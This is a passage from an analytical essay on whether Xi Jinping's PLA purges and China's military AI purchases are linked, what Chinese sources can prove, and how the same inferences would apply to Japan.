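Lim concludes that Xi is both purging the PLA and pursuing AI because he does not fully trust the PLA's competence. Xi removed Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two people at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience, while the PLA's newspaper was calling experienced commanders irreplaceable. He may be betting that AI can make up for the damage. Lim doubts that it can, because tighter political control makes honest reporting more dangerous and so gives the AI worse data.

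The two policies may instead have separate causes. Xi may have purged the generals for corruption or disloyalty and bought AI because the United States was buying it too. The Pentagon also has AI decision aids, and no purge prompted it to get them. PLA Daily was already defending human command in 2018, five years before the current wave of purges began.

On this reading, the vacancies are temporary, and Xi intends to fill them with officers rather than software. Some recent appointments support this reading. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that newly promoted full generals had taken charge of key commands, though acting officers still appeared to fill many other posts. In November, The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026) identified more new commanders. The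 best evidence for Lim's view is that the CMC still has only two members, although Lim says a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee could refill it.

If Lim is right, requests for AI command aids should have increased after the purges, especially from headquarters that lost their leaders. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task, and their data end in 2024, so their study cannot test this prediction.

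### What each kind of source can prove

Most of the evidence for the four inferences comes from three kinds of Chinese document.

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | What specialists argue and which problems they want solved | Whether commanders or leaders agree |
| PLA Daily | Which positions the CMC authorises | What officers believe or do |
| Procurement requests | What PLA units want to buy, and how soon | Whether the product worked or entered service |

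None of these documents, alone or together, shows which systems the PLA has fielded or how far its commanders trust them. An expert's complaint about opaque AI, an editorial on human command and a request for a planning aid are all consistent with either a PLA that uses AI in every headquarters or one that has left the software unused. Stokes points out that satellites also help less here than with most weapons, because they can photograph a new drone but not new software.

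Lim presents the PLA Daily articles as evidence against *China's AI Arsenal*, which suggests that the PLA may use AI as an alternative to inexperienced officers. The articles and the paper conflict less than they seem to, because a decision-support system by definition leaves the decision to a commander. The PLA could buy thousands of these systems without contradicting its newspaper. The disagreement is about whether a weak commander would ever reject the system's advice, which we can't determine from purchases or editorials.

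Any military has a reason to say that humans remain in control of its weapons, whether or not they do, so such statements deserve less belief than some others. At the end of 2025, the CMC issued disciplinary rules that warned against "fabricated training results". It had much less reason to invent this problem than to claim human control, so the rules are fairly strong evidence that fabrication happens, though they don't show how often.

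### Whether the same inferences would apply to Japan

Analysts who think inexperience explains Chinese behaviour should expect similar behaviour from other inexperienced forces. Japan's Self-Defense Forces, for example, have not fought a war since their creation in 1954. They too would have to judge military AI without combat data of their own, although they train closely with American forces that have such data.

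Japan's military also lacks recent combat experience, but few analysts would predict that AI will persuade a Japanese prime minister to start a war he cannot win, because Japan's parliament, free press and ally would all question an optimistic forecast. Russia, by contrast, had fought in Syria and eastern Ukraine before 2022, yet Vladimir Putin still badly misjudged the full invasion. Saddam Hussein had just fought Iran for eight years when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Sudduth writes that he did so without substantive consultation with his senior officers. The inference that AI will make Chinese leaders overconfident therefore depends much more on how a leader treats people who bring bad news than on how recently his army has fought.

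The comparison with Japan weakens the inference that untested weapons make China more cautious. Japan's constitution and public opinion adequately explain its own caution. China's caution over Taiwan may likewise have other causes, such as the economic cost of a war or the risk of fighting the United States.

Inferences about Chinese decisions are also open to mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that foreign leaders reason as the analyst would. In 1979 Deng Xiaoping sent an unready army to war, which an American analyst may think no sensible leader would do. He did so for political ends and, by Zhang's account, largely achieved them even though the troops fought badly. A leader with similar aims might accept AI that performs poorly, provided he expected to be able to stop the war when he chose.

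The escalation inference, by contrast, applies to Japan and the United States almost as much as to China. Any government could misread a crisis by relying on a decision aid it does not understand, and the United States has no combat records from a war with a nuclear-armed great power on which to train one.

Analysts may apply a double standard to promises to limit military AI. Many would believe Japan if it promised to keep humans in control of its weapons, but they tend to treat the same promise in PLA Daily as propaganda. Some of this difference is justified because Japanese legislators and journalists could expose a broken promise, but that does not make China's promise evidence that the PLA is doing the opposite.
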